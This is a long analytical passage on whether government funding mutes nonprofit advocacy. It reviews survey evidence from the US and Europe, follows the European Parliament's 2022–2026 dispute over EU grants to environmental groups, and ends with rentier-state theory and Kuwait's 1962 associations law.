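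Officials' preferences can produce the opposite mistake. Suppose a grant has no effect on behavior, but officials give 80 grants to quiet groups and 20 to active ones. Funded groups would average 14.4 contacts and unfunded groups 33.6, so the grants would seem to have reduced advocacy, when in fact most of the funded groups were already quiet.

Researchers can better separate the effect of funding from that of being an active group by comparing similarly active groups, provided they can measure activity. Chaves and colleagues scored each organization on its involvement in its community, using activities such as hosting outside speakers or running publicity campaigns. Accounting for this score reduced the estimated effect of funding among congregations by about a quarter on average, so some of the original difference came from the kind of congregation that seeks grants. Such a score will not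 capture everything that leads a group both to apply for grants and to lobby.

They also checked whether lobbying had brought in the public money. In five of 24 tests on the Twin Cities groups, political activity predicted more public money later, and in one it predicted less. Those links are too few to account for their results, but they suggest that some groups had won grants by lobbying.

Michele Crepaz and Marcel Hanegraaff looked for favoritism in how the EU funds interest groups. They surveyed 458 organizations from the EU's register of lobbyists in 2016 and 2018. Of these, 270 had applied for EU money, and 195 of the applicants had received it. Applicants who described their dealings with EU institutions as confrontational won funding about as often as those who described them as cooperative. Yet 46 percent of the 60 leaders who answered a further question believed that a group's attitude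 affected its chances.

This is fairly good evidence that officials did not punish the critics who applied. It does not cover critics who did not apply because they expected to lose. The main analysis also included only 193 applicants, so it could have missed a modest penalty.

### Why European results disagree

Neumayr, Schneider and Meyer (2015), in *Public Funding and Its Impact on Nonprofit Advocacy*, surveyed Austrian nonprofits and found that those relying heavily on public money advocated no less than others. Bloodgood and Tremblay-Boire (2017), in *Does government funding depoliticize non-governmental organizations?*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion using the EU register's entries for 1,105 NGOs, which list their budgets, sources of income and approximate spending on influencing EU institutions.

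Bloodgood and Tremblay-Boire estimated that a group with no public money would spend 36.4 percent of its budget on lobbying, and a group funded entirely by public money would spend 26.7 percent. For money from national governments alone, the estimates were 35 and 23.3 percent. EU money made no significant difference. They thought national governments had more reason to discourage critics, while the EU needed groups for their expertise and to make its decisions more legitimate.

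Lobbying can shrink as a share of a group's budget even if the group spends just as much on it. If a group with €1 million spends €300,000 on lobbying and then wins €500,000 to run a shelter, the share drops from 30 to 20 percent. Bloodgood and Tremblay-Boire reduced this problem by controlling for the size of each group's budget. They also found a small decline in the euros spent on lobbying, with 10 percent more public money associated with about 0.9 percent less spending.

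A bigger problem is that the register covers only lobbying of EU institutions. A charity with a Dutch government grant may do most of its lobbying in The Hague, so in this data it would look as if it had largely stopped lobbying. This could explain why national money seemed to reduce lobbying and EU money did not.

Bloodgood and Tremblay-Boire also considered whether outspoken groups simply avoid government money. They doubted it because a group's funding predicted its lobbying better than its field, such as energy or humanitarian aid, did. But groups in the same field can differ greatly in how outspoken they are, so this is a weak test. Their results also changed with how they measured funding and lobbying, which they gave as one reason earlier studies contradicted each other.

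*Taming Through Support?* (2024) also reports a negative effect, among about 4,500 youth organizations in nine European countries. The researchers drew their evidence from the organizations' websites, which let them include groups that might never answer a questionnaire. However, a club that criticizes its city council only in private meetings could count as inactive.

The most recent large study, *Between Decorporatization and Contract-Based Governance* (2026), compares surveys of Norway's national voluntary organizations from 1983 and 2013, with 1,120 and 933 responses. Groups that received more public money were more likely to have regular contact with parliament, the cabinet or the ministries, and this link was stronger in 2013. Groups that got a larger share of their budgets from government were also more likely to have such contact in both years. Public money grew from 7 percent of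 these organizations' income in 1997 to 22 percent in 2013, and the government attached more goals and reporting rules to it. Norwegian scholars had warned that these changes would weaken advocacy.

The finding is evidence against the idea that dependent groups withdraw from politics. However, the response rate fell from 68 percent to under 28 percent, and active groups may have been more willing to reply. The surveys also recorded how often groups talked to the authorities but not what they said, so a group that called a ministry every month may have been asking about its grant.

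### From protest to private contact

Researchers agree more about how public money affects the tactics of advocacy than about how it affects the amount. In *Advocacy on a Tightrope*, Carré, Oosterlynck and colleagues (2025) cite evidence that groups more dependent on public money rely more on cooperative advocacy, such as meetings and advisory work, than on confrontation. In Flanders, they found that heavily funded organizations concentrated on cooperative settings, where discussions were often about delivering services rather than making policy.

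American groups that depend on patrons seem, by contrast, to favor public pressure. But their patrons include foundations and rich donors, who have less to lose from a protest against a ministry than the ministry does.

A group that moves toward private contact with officials may have been co-opted, or it may have made a sensible choice, since a group that can speak directly to a minister has less need to march and may win more that way. The move mostly disadvantages people who are not in those conversations, because they cannot hear what the group gave up. To tell co-optation from a sensible choice, a researcher would need to know what the group asked for before and after it got the grant, and the surveys rarely include this.

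Heylen and Willems (2019), in *Writing blank checks?*, surveyed a representative sample of Belgian organizations, which deal with federal, regional and local governments. They argued that rules about who may receive money and how to spend it affect a group's contact with both the government that pays and those that don't. A Flemish grant tied to a Flemish program, for instance, gives a group reasons to call regional officials and may leave it less time for federal ones. Researchers who asked only about contact with one level of government could mistake this shift for a rise or fall in advocacy overall.

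Countries also differ in whether people understand a grant to allow criticism. Malin Arvidson, Håkan Johansson and Roberto Scaramuzzino (2018) found signs that public funding encouraged some Swedish organizations to moderate their criticism. With another colleague, they also described a Swedish "culture of advocacy", in which groups and officials understand public money to include a right to criticize. Criticism is less risky for a group when both sides expect it, though Swedish groups still seemed to avoid the loudest kind.

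Few of these studies separate operating grants from service contracts. Chaves and colleagues counted grants and contracts together. Bloodgood and Tremblay-Boire separated national money from EU money but did not compare operating grants with contracts. An operating grant to a women's lobby and a contract to run a shelter could have opposite effects on advocacy, and a combined estimate would show neither.

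### Does a grant open officials' doors?

A group's access to officials depends on whether they want to hear from it, as well as on its own advocacy. Crepaz, Hanegraaff and Rosa Sanchez Salgado (2021) used a survey of more than 2,000 organizations in Belgium, Italy, the Netherlands and Slovenia and at the EU level to distinguish contacts that groups started from contacts that officials started.

Funded and unfunded groups approached policymakers about equally often, roughly eight times a year. But policymakers approached funded groups about six times a year and similar unfunded groups about four and a half times. The pattern held everywhere except Slovenia, where many groups depend on the state and officials seldom call any of them.

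The researchers suggested that a grant serves as an endorsement. An official filling a seat on an advisory committee may know little about the candidates, but she knows that another office has checked one group's accounts and found it reliable. If so, public money helps a group beyond what the money can buy, and an unfunded rival misses out on being consulted as well as on the grant.

Because every answer came from a single survey, the researchers could not tell whether the calls began before or after the grant arrived. Officials may give both money and invitations to groups they already know and like. The researchers controlled for budget, age, type of group and other differences, and they found the same result after accounting for how confrontational a group was.

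The increase in invitations associated with a grant was especially large for groups that were already well off. EU funding tends to favor established civil-society groups, so they may also get a disproportionate share of the extra access.

### Advocacy with gloves on

Interviewers have heard more about caution than one would expect from the surveys. In *Advocacy with Gloves On* (2010), Jenny Onyx and colleagues described community organizations in New South Wales and Queensland that still advocated but had become more careful about how they did it. They built relationships with officials and made their case more through cooperation than open conflict.

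Australian groups had reasons to be cautious about advocacy. In 2003 the federal government proposed a bill that would have denied charitable status to groups that engaged in it, then withdrew the bill after public criticism. In 2004 the Australia Institute, a left-leaning think tank, surveyed about 290 NGOs, and roughly nine in ten said that critics risked losing government money. The think tank opposed the government's approach, and angry groups may have been more likely to reply, but only a very unrepresentative sample would produce that figure if the fear were rare.

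American leaders have described similar experiences. Melissa Stone (1996) studied an organization for children with intellectual disabilities that received more than $4 million from a state government. When the state planned cuts to community programs, the organization's board wondered how it could lead the opposition while taking the state's money. The organization eventually split in two, one to advocate and the other to hold the contracts.

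In 2003 Andrew Natsios, who ran the US government's aid agency, told NGOs working in Iraq that they were "arms of the U.S. government" and threatened to replace those that did not support American policy. Nonprofit executives have also reported that officials sent them fewer clients or left them out of meetings after they spoke up. Researchers generally think such punishment is rare, but a director who has heard of one case may not want to risk it.

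Many leaders also misunderstand the law. In Berry's 2000 survey, 68 percent of executives believed that an organization with some government funding could not lobby at all, when American rules forbid only lobbying with the government's money. Officials sometimes add to the confusion. In 2003, while Congress was debating the renewal of Head Start, the preschool program, a federal official wrote to every local program that the law restricted its political activities, and warned that an advocacy campaign by the National Head Start Association seemed to encourage breaking it. The association's president replied that staff and parents could tell Congress what they thought, as long as they did not spend federal money doing so.

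In the same survey, Berry found that this mistake was widespread and found no relationship between dependence on public money and lobbying. The two results are compatible. On most questionnaires, groups report whether they contacted officials, so a polite request counts the same as an angry one. Executives may also call their work "education" and honestly report that they never lobby.

Bloodgood and Tremblay-Boire point out that organizations with no government funding can also hesitate to criticize the government, because they may want funding later. If funded and unfunded groups both hold back, comparing them will show no difference, even though the prospect of money has made both less critical.

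Surveys can also mislead when an organization splits, as Stone's did. A survey taken afterward would have found one group that received public money and did not lobby, and another that lobbied without public money. It would have seemed that funding keeps groups from advocating, although the same people might have been advocating as much as ever.

Interviews can also mislead. Researchers often seek out organizations with a relevant experience to describe, and a leader may blame the funder for timidity that began with the board. Leaders who have censored themselves may not admit it, or may have come to see it as good judgment. Interviews show convincingly that self-censorship happens and how it works, but not how common it is.

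### What happens when the rules change

Researchers can avoid much of the selection problem by studying sudden cuts and new rules. If a government changes the terms for every group at once, officials cannot pick the groups that advocate less, and researchers can compare the same groups before and after. None of the surveys of American or European groups described here did this. The Twin Cities study came closest, by following the same organizations for fourteen years, but their funding changed for many different reasons.

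The clearest study of an abrupt change concerns foreign money in Ethiopia. A 2009 law barred organizations from working on human rights and other sensitive subjects if they got more than 10 percent of their income from abroad. Kendra Dupuy, James Ron and Aseem Prakash (2015) found that most local human rights groups disappeared, as did most "briefcase" NGOs, which had existed mainly to collect grants. Many of the survivors changed their public identity or moved to permitted work such as development.

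These groups could advocate only because outsiders paid, and they had too little local support to replace the money. But Ethiopia was an authoritarian state, and the law prohibited the work as well as restricting the funding, so the study cannot show how much damage a funding cut alone would have done. It also provides little evidence of whether foreign donors had made the groups cautious while the money lasted.

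Canada's 2006 ban on paying for advocacy would have been a better test, because the groups could still lawfully advocate with other money. But most of the evidence about its effects comes from testimony and interviews the groups gave after losing their funding.

### Survival and members

A funder may also affect advocacy by keeping a group open or letting it close. Hoefer (1999), in *Protection, Prizes or Patrons?*, surveyed 127 human service advocacy organizations in Washington about how they started and survived. The results supported the explanations that people organize to protect their interests and that patrons provide money. They did not support the idea that groups attract members by offering "prizes", which are similar to the benefits Mancur Olson described as unavailable to outsiders. The results match Jack Walker's findings about citizen groups, but both researchers could survey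 only organizations that still existed.

Missing the organizations that closed is a serious gap in a study of survival. If a government cuts off its loudest critics and they close, a survey five years later will reach only the groups that were careful or had other income, and funding will look harmless. In the Twin Cities panel, small or new organizations were the most likely to drop out. Researchers can reduce the problem by starting from an old list of organizations and tracing what happened to each, though they may still struggle to learn why a group closed.

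Heylen (2018), in *Doing Well or Doing Good?*, studied survival by asking leaders how likely they thought their organizations were to last. He reasoned that government money could make closure more likely, because a new minister can withdraw it, while a recognized place on advisory councils should make closure less likely. Many funded groups have both, so the net effect isn't obvious. Leaders' worries are also an imperfect guide to survival, since some organizations last for decades despite them.

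The same dependence might loosen a group's ties to its members. A group funded mainly by grants may lose little income when dissatisfied members leave, unlike one that depends on dues. Its leaders may also need some freedom from members' immediate demands to bargain with officials year after year. Heylen expected public funding to weaken members' influence for these reasons, but concluded that under some conditions a group can keep a stable membership, maintain contact with policymakers and survive. Internal rules can help, for example by giving members a vote on policy that binds the professional staff.

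A group can lose touch with its members for reasons unrelated to government. Greenpeace lost about 21,000 members in Belgium, nearly a fifth of the total, over three years in the 2010s. One of its directors had been commuting by plane from Luxembourg to Amsterdam twice a month. Greenpeace relied on members' donations to fund its work, so it had to send staff into the streets to recruit replacements.

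## The European Parliament's dispute over grants to environmental groups, 2022–2026

In December 2022 Belgian police arrested a vice-president of the European Parliament, a former member and several others on suspicion of taking money from Qatar and Morocco to influence the Parliament. The former member ran a human rights group in Brussels, and investigators suspected he had used it as cover. The affair, which newspapers called Qatargate, was about foreign bribes rather than EU grants, but it made many lawmakers more suspicious of nongovernmental organizations (NGOs). Over the next four years the Parliament's center-right and far-right groups directed that suspicion at the EU's operating grants to environmental groups.

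Some of the complaints were older. In January 2024 the Parliament passed a resolution calling for more transparency about EU-funded NGOs. Its opening clauses cited a 2010 study of NGO finances and a critical 2018 audit.

### Contracts that mentioned lobbying

In May 2024 the Commission told its staff that grant agreements should not require recipients to lobby EU institutions. It cited a risk to the EU's reputation, not a breach of the law. It also screened existing contracts, and 47 failed, according to Brussels Signal's *Transparency International pressured party to remove MEP demanding transparency on EC contracts* (2025). Most of the 47 were with NGOs, chiefly climate and environmental groups, and many of the groups had signed before the guidance was issued. Later that year CINEA, the agency that runs the EU's LIFE environment program, notified groups with operating grants that they could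 no longer use the money to lobby EU institutions.

The issue became public in January 2025, when the Dutch newspaper De Telegraaf reported that the Commission had paid environmental groups that supported the Green Deal, its package of climate and nature laws, according to *Fondi Ue alle Ong, 41 milioni sotto esame* (Caccioppoli, 2026). Piotr Serafin, the budget commissioner, conceded that some departments had been wrong to sign agreements obliging groups to lobby members of the Parliament. But in a debate on January 22, the Commission also told lawmakers that LIFE supported groups involved in "developing, implementing and enforcing" EU law because the Parliament and the Council had decided that it should (European Parliament, 2025).

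Environmental groups said that nobody had told them whom to lobby. That claim and Serafin's concession can both be true because of how LIFE grants work. A group might write in its application that it will meet twenty members of the Parliament about a pesticide law. Evaluators score the plan, and CINEA accepts it and attaches it to the grant agreement. The meetings were the group's own idea, but it has promised them in a contract with an EU agency. A lawmaker who reads only the contract will see the EU's executive paying for visits to her office. The detailed plans were not public, so outsiders could not check who had proposed which activities.

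Members of the center-right European People's Party (EPP), the Parliament's largest group, tried to block LIFE's spending plan for the following years. On March 31, 2025, the environment committee rejected their objection by one vote. The next day the Commission conceded much of the critics' argument, acknowledging that some environmental groups' work programs had contained "undue lobbying activities" and promising stronger safeguards.

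### What the auditors found

The European Court of Auditors, which checks the EU's spending, published *Transparency of EU funding granted to NGOs* on April 7, 2025. The report covers money for the EU's internal policies, which exclude foreign aid, from 2021 through 2023. NGOs were due to receive €7.4 billion. The Commission reported committing €4.8 billion of this, directly or through partner bodies, and national authorities reported granting the other €2.6 billion from EU funds for social programs and migration. Operating grants reserved for NGOs came to €261 million, about 3.5 percent of the total.

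The auditors drew a random sample of 90 recipients. Thirty got their money directly from the Commission, thirty through partner bodies such as the national agencies that run the Erasmus+ education program, and thirty from authorities in Germany, Spain and Sweden.

The auditors concluded that nobody has a reliable overview of what the EU gives NGOs. Organizations declare for themselves whether they are NGOs, and the Commission does not check whether a government controls them. Of the 30 recipients it funded directly, it had wrongly recorded eight as NGOs. One was a large energy research institute governed entirely by representatives of public authorities. The official database also showed €1.36 billion going to partner bodies that counted as NGOs. The auditors examined three of these bodies and found that only 10 percent of the money had gone on to NGOs. The €7.4 billion probably overstates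 what charities and campaigners receive, although the auditors also found 70 apparent NGOs that the Commission had not counted.

Between 2014 and 2023, 30 of more than 4,400 NGOs received over 40 percent of the Commission's direct payments. In environment and climate policy, the top 30 of about 300 received 52 percent. This fits Crepaz and Hanegraaff's finding that established applicants have an advantage. The auditors could trace the finances of 51 organizations in their sample, and more than 85 percent of these got most of their funding from public sources. The EU was the main source for half of the 51.

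The auditors had little to report on lobbying, but they came across two LIFE operating grants that paid for advocacy with policymakers. One agreement included meetings with members of the Parliament and senior Commission representatives, which the EU's public funding website did not mention. No law required the Commission to publish this, but the auditors thought EU-funded advocacy was sensitive enough that it should. Two grants are too few to show how common such clauses were. The auditors also did not test whether the Commission was following its 2024 guidance, because their audit covered funding only up to the end of 2023.

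Laima Andrikienė, who led the audit, told reporters that in the auditors' view "the rules allowed NGOs to lobby" and that any change was for legislators to decide (Euronews, 2025).

Each side emphasized the parts of the auditors' report that supported its position. Niclas Herbst, the EPP member who chairs the budgetary control committee, said the auditors had confirmed his criticism of NGO funding, while Euronews (2025) noted that they had found no evidence of wrongdoing in their sample. Kergueno (2025), writing for the anticorruption group Transparency International in *Setting the record straight*, replied that most of the report's findings would apply to any recipient of EU money, including companies. That is a fair point about late and incomplete figures, since the same disclosure rules cover all recipients, but it is less persuasive about operating grants, because the Commission set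 aside €261 million of these for NGOs alone.

On April 8 Herbst's committee voted on its yearly review of the Commission's spending. Members broadly agreed on a text that expressed "deep concern" about the design of some LIFE contracts, according to Table.Media's *NGO contracts* (2025). The text also reminded the Commission of the separation of powers, according to the headline of Agence Europe's *European Parliament's Committee on Budgetary Control reminds Commission*. But members rejected a proposal from the Hungarian and French far right to condemn an "enormous EU-NGO propaganda complex", and turned down a call by the EPP's Monika Hohlmeier for a separate audit of LIFE, Euronews (2025) reported.

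### The Scrutiny Working Group

In June 2025 German newspapers reported on contracts with environmental groups that had fought coal plants in court. The European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR), a group led by the party of Italy's prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, wanted a full committee of inquiry. Two groups further to the right, Patriots for Europe and Europe of Sovereign Nations, supported the idea.

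The EPP proposed a smaller body, a working group inside the budgetary control committee. Announcing it on June 19, the EPP Group (2025) presented itself as the sensible middle between a far right that avoided "meaningful action" and a left that wanted no rules for NGOs at all. However, according to Civil Society Europe (2025), an umbrella organization for the groups under investigation, the majority that created the working group consisted of the EPP and two groups to its right, ECR and the Patriots. In *ECR welcomes compromise on NGO transparency*, the ECR Group's co-chairman, Nicola Procaccini, accepted the smaller body and said the debate was about contracts that might "blur the line between policy participation and institutional lobbying", not about NGOs as such.

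The Parliament's working group on NGO funding was meant to have 13 members and work for six months. When it started in November, it had nine members, five of them from the EPP, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament's working group to investigate NGO funding has been launched*. Table.Media's *EU Commission's NGO contracts* (2025) reported that every political group to the left of the EPP was boycotting it. Civil-society organizations had called for the boycott in a letter of November 17, which Engelbrecht-Bogdanov made public in *Joint civil society letter calling for boycott of NGO scrutiny working group* (2025). Human Rights Watch's *EU Right Wing Lawmakers Target Civil Society* (2025) called the inquiry superfluous and said it looked like a "political witch hunt".

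Some objections were about procedure. The Good Lobby noted in *EU Parliament's NGOs scrutiny group starts on the wrong foot* that, on the morning of the first meeting, November 26, the Parliament had not published the group's full membership, its mandate or the day's agenda. Agence Europe's *First meeting of European Parliament working group on NGO funding* lists the conditions that Vlad Vasile-Voiculescu, a Romanian liberal, had set for taking part: the group had to examine everyone who received EU money, give all political groups full access to the documents, and involve the Court of Auditors. He thought that joining such a flawed process would only legitimize it.

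The boycott denied the inquiry cross-party support and left the writing to Dirk Gotink, a Dutch member of the EPP, and Carlo Fidanza, from Meloni's party, who had both largely made up their minds. They took a year instead of six months. According to Mulder (2026), in *EU Friday*, the group examined 119 contracts between the Commission and NGOs or consultants, 63 of which were flagged for "reputational risk". Caccioppoli put the sum under scrutiny at €41 million. The flags reflect the same worry about the EU's image that had led the Commission to issue its guidance in 2024, and are not findings of misconduct.

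The working group adopted the report on November 24, 2026, by seven votes to five. It had started with nine members, so some of the boycotters probably came in to vote no. According to Giufrè (2026), in *Last week, the EPP did it again*, the report found no concrete proof that the Commission had paid NGOs to lobby on its behalf or that anyone had broken EU law. Mulder, who read the draft, adds that it found no financial misconduct and no influence on legislation. Both are openly hostile to the inquiry, but their account fits what Gotink said in February, that the aim was not to establish whether anything was illegal but "whether politically it is undesirable".

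### A ban on grants or on lobbying?

The draft contained 23 recommendations, and sources disagree about the main one. Mulder describes a full ban on operating grants for civil-society organizations. Giufrè writes that the report would stop NGOs from using EU money for lobbying and advocacy, and would exclude proven offenders from EU funding for at least five years. Katzemich (2026), in *Defunding*, describes the same narrower ban and says it would cover lobbying of both national and EU institutions. Agence Europe's headline also refers to a ban on EU funding for environmental groups' lobbying.

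Most accounts therefore favor the narrower version, but the two may be compatible. Mulder also says that groups could lose project grants if they broke a rule against lobbying. Such a rule would still serve a purpose if operating grants ended, so the report could contain both.

A group with a LIFE grant of €630,000 and €270,000 of its own money would lose the whole grant under a full ban. The narrower ban would let it keep the grant and lobby with its own money, much as American nonprofits have done since 1984.

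But a LIFE grant has to be matched, and the group already uses its €270,000 for that. If it moves €100,000 into lobbying, and LIFE no longer counts lobbying as part of the agreed work, the remaining €170,000 can match a grant of only about €397,000 at LIFE's maximum rate of 70 percent. The group would lose about €233,000 of public money by spending €100,000 of its own on lobbying. A group with generous donors could avoid this by raising more, but poorer groups usually can't.

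The penalty, five years without EU money, might matter even more than the arithmetic. Many American nonprofit directors wrongly believed that a grant barred them from lobbying. A European director who is unsure whether a briefing for a lawmaker counts as advocacy might well decide not to send it.

### Lawful but undesirable

The center-right's main argument is constitutional. If the Commission, which proposes the laws, also pays organizations to lobby lawmakers, it gets a second chance to influence the vote, using money that lawmakers granted it. Brussels Signal reported the view that such cooperation between the Commission and NGOs was legally but not politically defensible, and that most member states would forbid it. The claim about member states is doubtful in general, since countries such as Sweden fund groups that criticize the government, but a contract that names lawmakers to be lobbied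 is unusual.

Gotink also said he had learned from the hearings that some Commission departments had offered NGOs money to influence other departments. He saw this as further evidence that officials were using public money in their own policy disputes. Jack Walker had noticed American agencies using groups in a similar way. A department that wants stricter pesticide rules, for example, may find an outside ally more useful than writing to the agriculture department again. When the working group adopted the report, Gotink's party, the EPP Group, announced it under the headline *No more parallel lobbying at taxpayers' expense* (2026). This is close to the charge of self-lobbying that Christopher Snowdon had made in Britain.

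The complaint about secrecy has the most evidence behind it. Anyone could look up how much a group received, but not the detailed work program it had agreed to carry out, and the auditors objected to this too. Gotink and Fidanza proposed independent checks and making the contracts public. Publishing them would cost little and would let voters read the work programs themselves instead of relying on either side's account.

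The EU's new rule against describing such lobbying in LIFE work programs may reduce transparency. The Commission can now truthfully say that its contracts do not call for lobbying. But even if it published every work program, readers would learn less about how funded groups deal with lawmakers than they would have from the old ones.

The groups reply that they wrote their own plans and that critics have mistaken these for orders from the Commission. Katzemich of LobbyControl, a German organization that monitors lobbying, says the contracts require applicants to explain in detail how they will use the money, and that Hohlmeier presented these explanations as the Commission's instructions. The newspaper Die Welt reported that NGOs had taken coal plants to court on the Commission's behalf. LobbyControl complained about the articles to the German Press Council, which reprimanded the paper for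 seriously misleading its readers.

The European Environmental Bureau, a federation of environmental groups, complained that its opponents had invented a scandal, investigated it, found nothing and then used the same accusations to justify cutting funding. The complaint is largely justified if the alleged scandal was that Brussels gave activists secret orders. But it does not answer Gotink's narrower claim that an executive should not pay for the lobbying of a legislature, which would apply even if the groups had proposed the lobbying themselves.

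A weaker defense is Mulder's point that an executive agency, CINEA, handed out the money in the coal cases, rather than the Commission. This does little to answer an argument about the separation of powers, because CINEA exists to run programs for the Commission. The Commission gave a better reply in January 2025. The Parliament and the Council passed the law under which LIFE supports groups that help develop EU legislation, and they could hardly have expected those groups never to talk to legislators.

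### Small grants and large lobbying budgets

The groups also say they need the grants to balance business lobbying. LobbyControl and Corporate Europe Observatory calculated in June 2026 that the largest companies and trade associations in the EU's register had spent €382 million on lobbying in the previous year. Katzemich compares this with about €15.6 million in operating grants for climate and environmental groups.

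That comparison is somewhat uneven, because the €382 million covers lobbying on every subject, from medicines to data protection, while the €15.6 million is for one field. Operating grants to NGOs in all the fields the auditors examined averaged €87 million a year between 2021 and 2023, which would lower the ratio to a little over four to one. However, the €382 million leaves out smaller companies, and the grants pay for much besides lobbying, such as research, training and accounting. Environmental groups also raise money from members and foundations, but none of these figures suggests that they outspend business.

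Money is also a poor measure of influence. A well-timed amendment from a small group can matter more than a trade association's spending on events. The figures are still useful for judging the scale of the dispute. Over three years, LIFE's operating grants would come to less than 1 percent of the €7.4 billion that the auditors examined. These grants have drawn most of the attention because they pay for people who try to change laws, and because those laws have recently been among the most bitterly contested in Brussels.

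### Health groups and a new strategy

Groups can also lose their grants without anyone accusing them of lobbying. EU4Health, the EU's health program, had paid operating grants to patient groups and public health campaign groups. Governments cut the program's budget by €1 billion in 2024, partly to find money for Ukraine, and in 2025 the Commission left the grants out of its plans for the year. Groups that had counted on the money warned they would have to lay off staff. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU bodies, opened an inquiry into the Commission's handling of the grants.

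The health groups had no protection like the 1973 court ruling that stopped Richard Nixon from dismantling community action. A group with a good record has no right to another year's grant if the Commission does not invite applications.

In November 2025, two weeks before the working group first met, the Commission published its first strategy for civil society. In passages quoted by Civil Society Europe, the Commission called engagement with civil society "a cornerstone of EU policy making" and said that organizations needed sustainable funding to operate independently. It also promised a Civil Society Platform, a permanent forum for regular talks between organizations and the Commission. This would be a step toward the advisory status that the Commission refused them in 2000. But the strategy is not law, and the forum would be less useful to groups that can no longer pay staff to attend.

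### The budget for 2028–2034

The EU's current seven-year budget runs until the end of 2027. In July 2025 the Commission proposed a budget of almost €2 trillion for the next seven years, with no separate LIFE program. Much of what LIFE does would move, along with EU4Health, into a European Competitiveness Fund worth hundreds of billions of euros and meant mainly to strengthen European industry. Groups that work on rights, equality and culture would fare better, because the Commission proposed to combine the programs that fund them into a new one, AgoraEU, with about twice as much money as before.

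The merger could end operating grants to environmental groups without any vote to abolish them. Since Britain won its case in 1998, the Commission has needed a law that authorizes this kind of spending, and for these grants that law is the LIFE regulation. If the law creating the new fund does not mention the grants, the Commission may have no clear basis for paying them. Lawmakers who want to keep the grants will therefore have to get a short provision for them into a law that is mostly about industry.

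Gotink and Fidanza want their report sent to the Commission, the Council and the member states to influence these negotiations. The report is not binding, and according to Giufrè, neither the committee nor the full Parliament will vote on it.

The laws that set up the new programs need a majority in the Parliament. Since the 2024 election, the EPP and the groups to its right have had enough seats to form one, though the defeat of the LIFE objection in committee showed that they cannot always count on it. They used that majority on November 25, 2026, the day after the working group adopted its report, to speed up environmental assessments and call for a review of the EU's main nature laws. The Socialists and the liberal Renew group responded by suspending talks with the EPP on cooperation for the rest of the Parliament's term. They want a written guarantee that the EPP will stop voting with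 the far right. The EPP, in turn, needs their support to reelect its member Roberta Metsola as the Parliament's president in January, which is also part of the talks.

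## What oil-rich states did with organized groups

The governments that funded advocates in Washington, Ottawa, London and Brussels got most of their money from taxes, directly or through member states. The oil monarchies of the Persian Gulf have had income from oil, which makes them the closest observed case of governments whose money does not come from their people's work. The same might be true of a state funded by AI. Kuwait has had a law providing public money for associations since 1962, which suggests that governments do not support organized groups only because they need what the members earn.

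### Income without taxpayers

Economists use "rent" to mean income from owning something scarce, such as an oil field, rather than from work or risk. The Egyptian economist Hazem Beblawi (1987), in *The Rentier State in the Arab World*, defined a rentier state as one whose economy depends mainly on rent from abroad. Only a few people produce this rent, the rest distribute or spend it, and the government receives it first. The Arab oil states of the 1980s fitted this definition closely, since oil brought in more than 90 percent of their budget revenue and employed no more than 2 or 3 percent of their workers.

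In early modern Europe, governments depended on taxes, and taxpayers demanded a say in return. Oil states spent money while collecting almost no tax from their citizens, who were, Beblawi wrote, "far less demanding in terms of political participation". In the early 1950s Kuwait's ruler, Sheikh Abdullah al-Salim, gave the country's leading families a stake in the new state by buying their land at prices that bore little relation to its market value.

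Giacomo Luciani, who edited a book on rentier states with Beblawi, distinguished production states, which need a growing economy to tax, from allocation states, whose main task is to hand out money. He thought allocation discouraged people from organizing, because someone unhappy with his share of the oil money does better to seek a favor for himself than to join others in the same position. Unlike Mancur Olson's free rider, who wants what the group is fighting for, this person can get something for himself without any group.

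People in oil-rich states still make demands, but often for money. When Kuwait's unofficial stock market crashed in 1982, the government compensated "small" investors, including some who were owed as much as $6.75 million.

Beblawi also described foreign workers in the Gulf, whose position the theory doesn't explain so easily. They did much of the productive work but had no political rights, and he called them part of the labor force but not of the society. The state needed their work and hardly needed that of its citizens, who nonetheless had some political voice and received most of the benefits.

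### Ross's test of the theory

Scholars of the Middle East had trouble testing these ideas because nearly every government in the region was authoritarian, with or without oil. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross used data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997. He scored each government from 0 (a complete autocracy) to 10 (a full democracy) and measured reliance on oil by dividing the value of fuel exports by the size of the economy. Greater reliance on oil predicted a lower score five years later, after allowing for a state's earlier score, its income, the Muslim share of its population, the year, and whether it belonged to the OECD, a club of mostly Western rich countries. A state as reliant on oil as Kuwait would score about 1.5 points lower because of the oil alone.

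Ross considered several explanations, including that oil pays for larger security forces. In what he called the "rentier effect", low taxes give people less reason to demand accountability, and generous spending buys off discontent. He argued that governments also use oil money to keep independent groups from forming, which is the "group formation effect". Specialists disagreed about whether governments did this on purpose. Ruth First found no consistent policy in Libya against an independent business class, although the state's own ventures left it little room. Kiren Chaudhry argued that in the 1970s governments across the region "deliberately destroyed independent civil institutions" and created others to serve their own political aims.

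Ross had no count of associations, so he tested this with the government's share of the economy, reasoning that a bigger government leaves less room for independent groups. States with bigger governments did tend to move away from democracy. But if oil hurt democracy by paying for a big government that crowded groups out, the estimated effect of oil should have shrunk when Ross added the size of government to his model. It did not shrink at all, though it shrank by 17 percent when he added taxes and by 7 percent when he added government consumption.

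Ross called his results consistent with all three parts of the rentier effect, but they support the group formation effect least. Government size is also a poor proxy for control, since the Scandinavian countries have big governments and many associations. Ross reported in a footnote that oil no longer had a significant effect when he compared each country only with itself over time. His main finding therefore rests largely on comparisons between oil states and other states, which differ in much besides oil.

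### Kuwait's licensed associations

Kuwait's rules for associations are more direct evidence. In August 1962, about a year after independence, Sheikh Abdullah, who had bought the land, signed *Law No. 24 of the Year 1962* (1962). It lets ten or more Kuwaitis found a social, cultural, religious or sporting society if the Interior Ministry approves the founders and the Ministry of Social Affairs and Labor agrees to register it. If that ministry refuses, the founders can appeal to its minister, whose decision is final. Members elect the board and review the budget. Foreigners cannot be founders or sit on the board.

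The law also requires the social affairs ministry to set aside money for societies. Officials choosing recipients are supposed to consider whether a group fills gaps in social or cultural care. They are also supposed to consider whether it is gaining members and collecting their dues, which gives societies a financial reason to keep real members.

In return the ministry gets nearly complete control. It can cut off a society's funding, inspect its books, send someone to members' meetings, replace its elected board with an appointed one, or dissolve it. In Collier and Collier's terms, both the inducements and the constraints are high. A society also needs permission to collect money from the public or accept it from abroad. When the US government tried to stop funding the Child Development Group of Mississippi, a Presbyterian board helped rescue it. A Kuwaiti society in the same position would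 need the ministry's permission to accept money from a foreign church.

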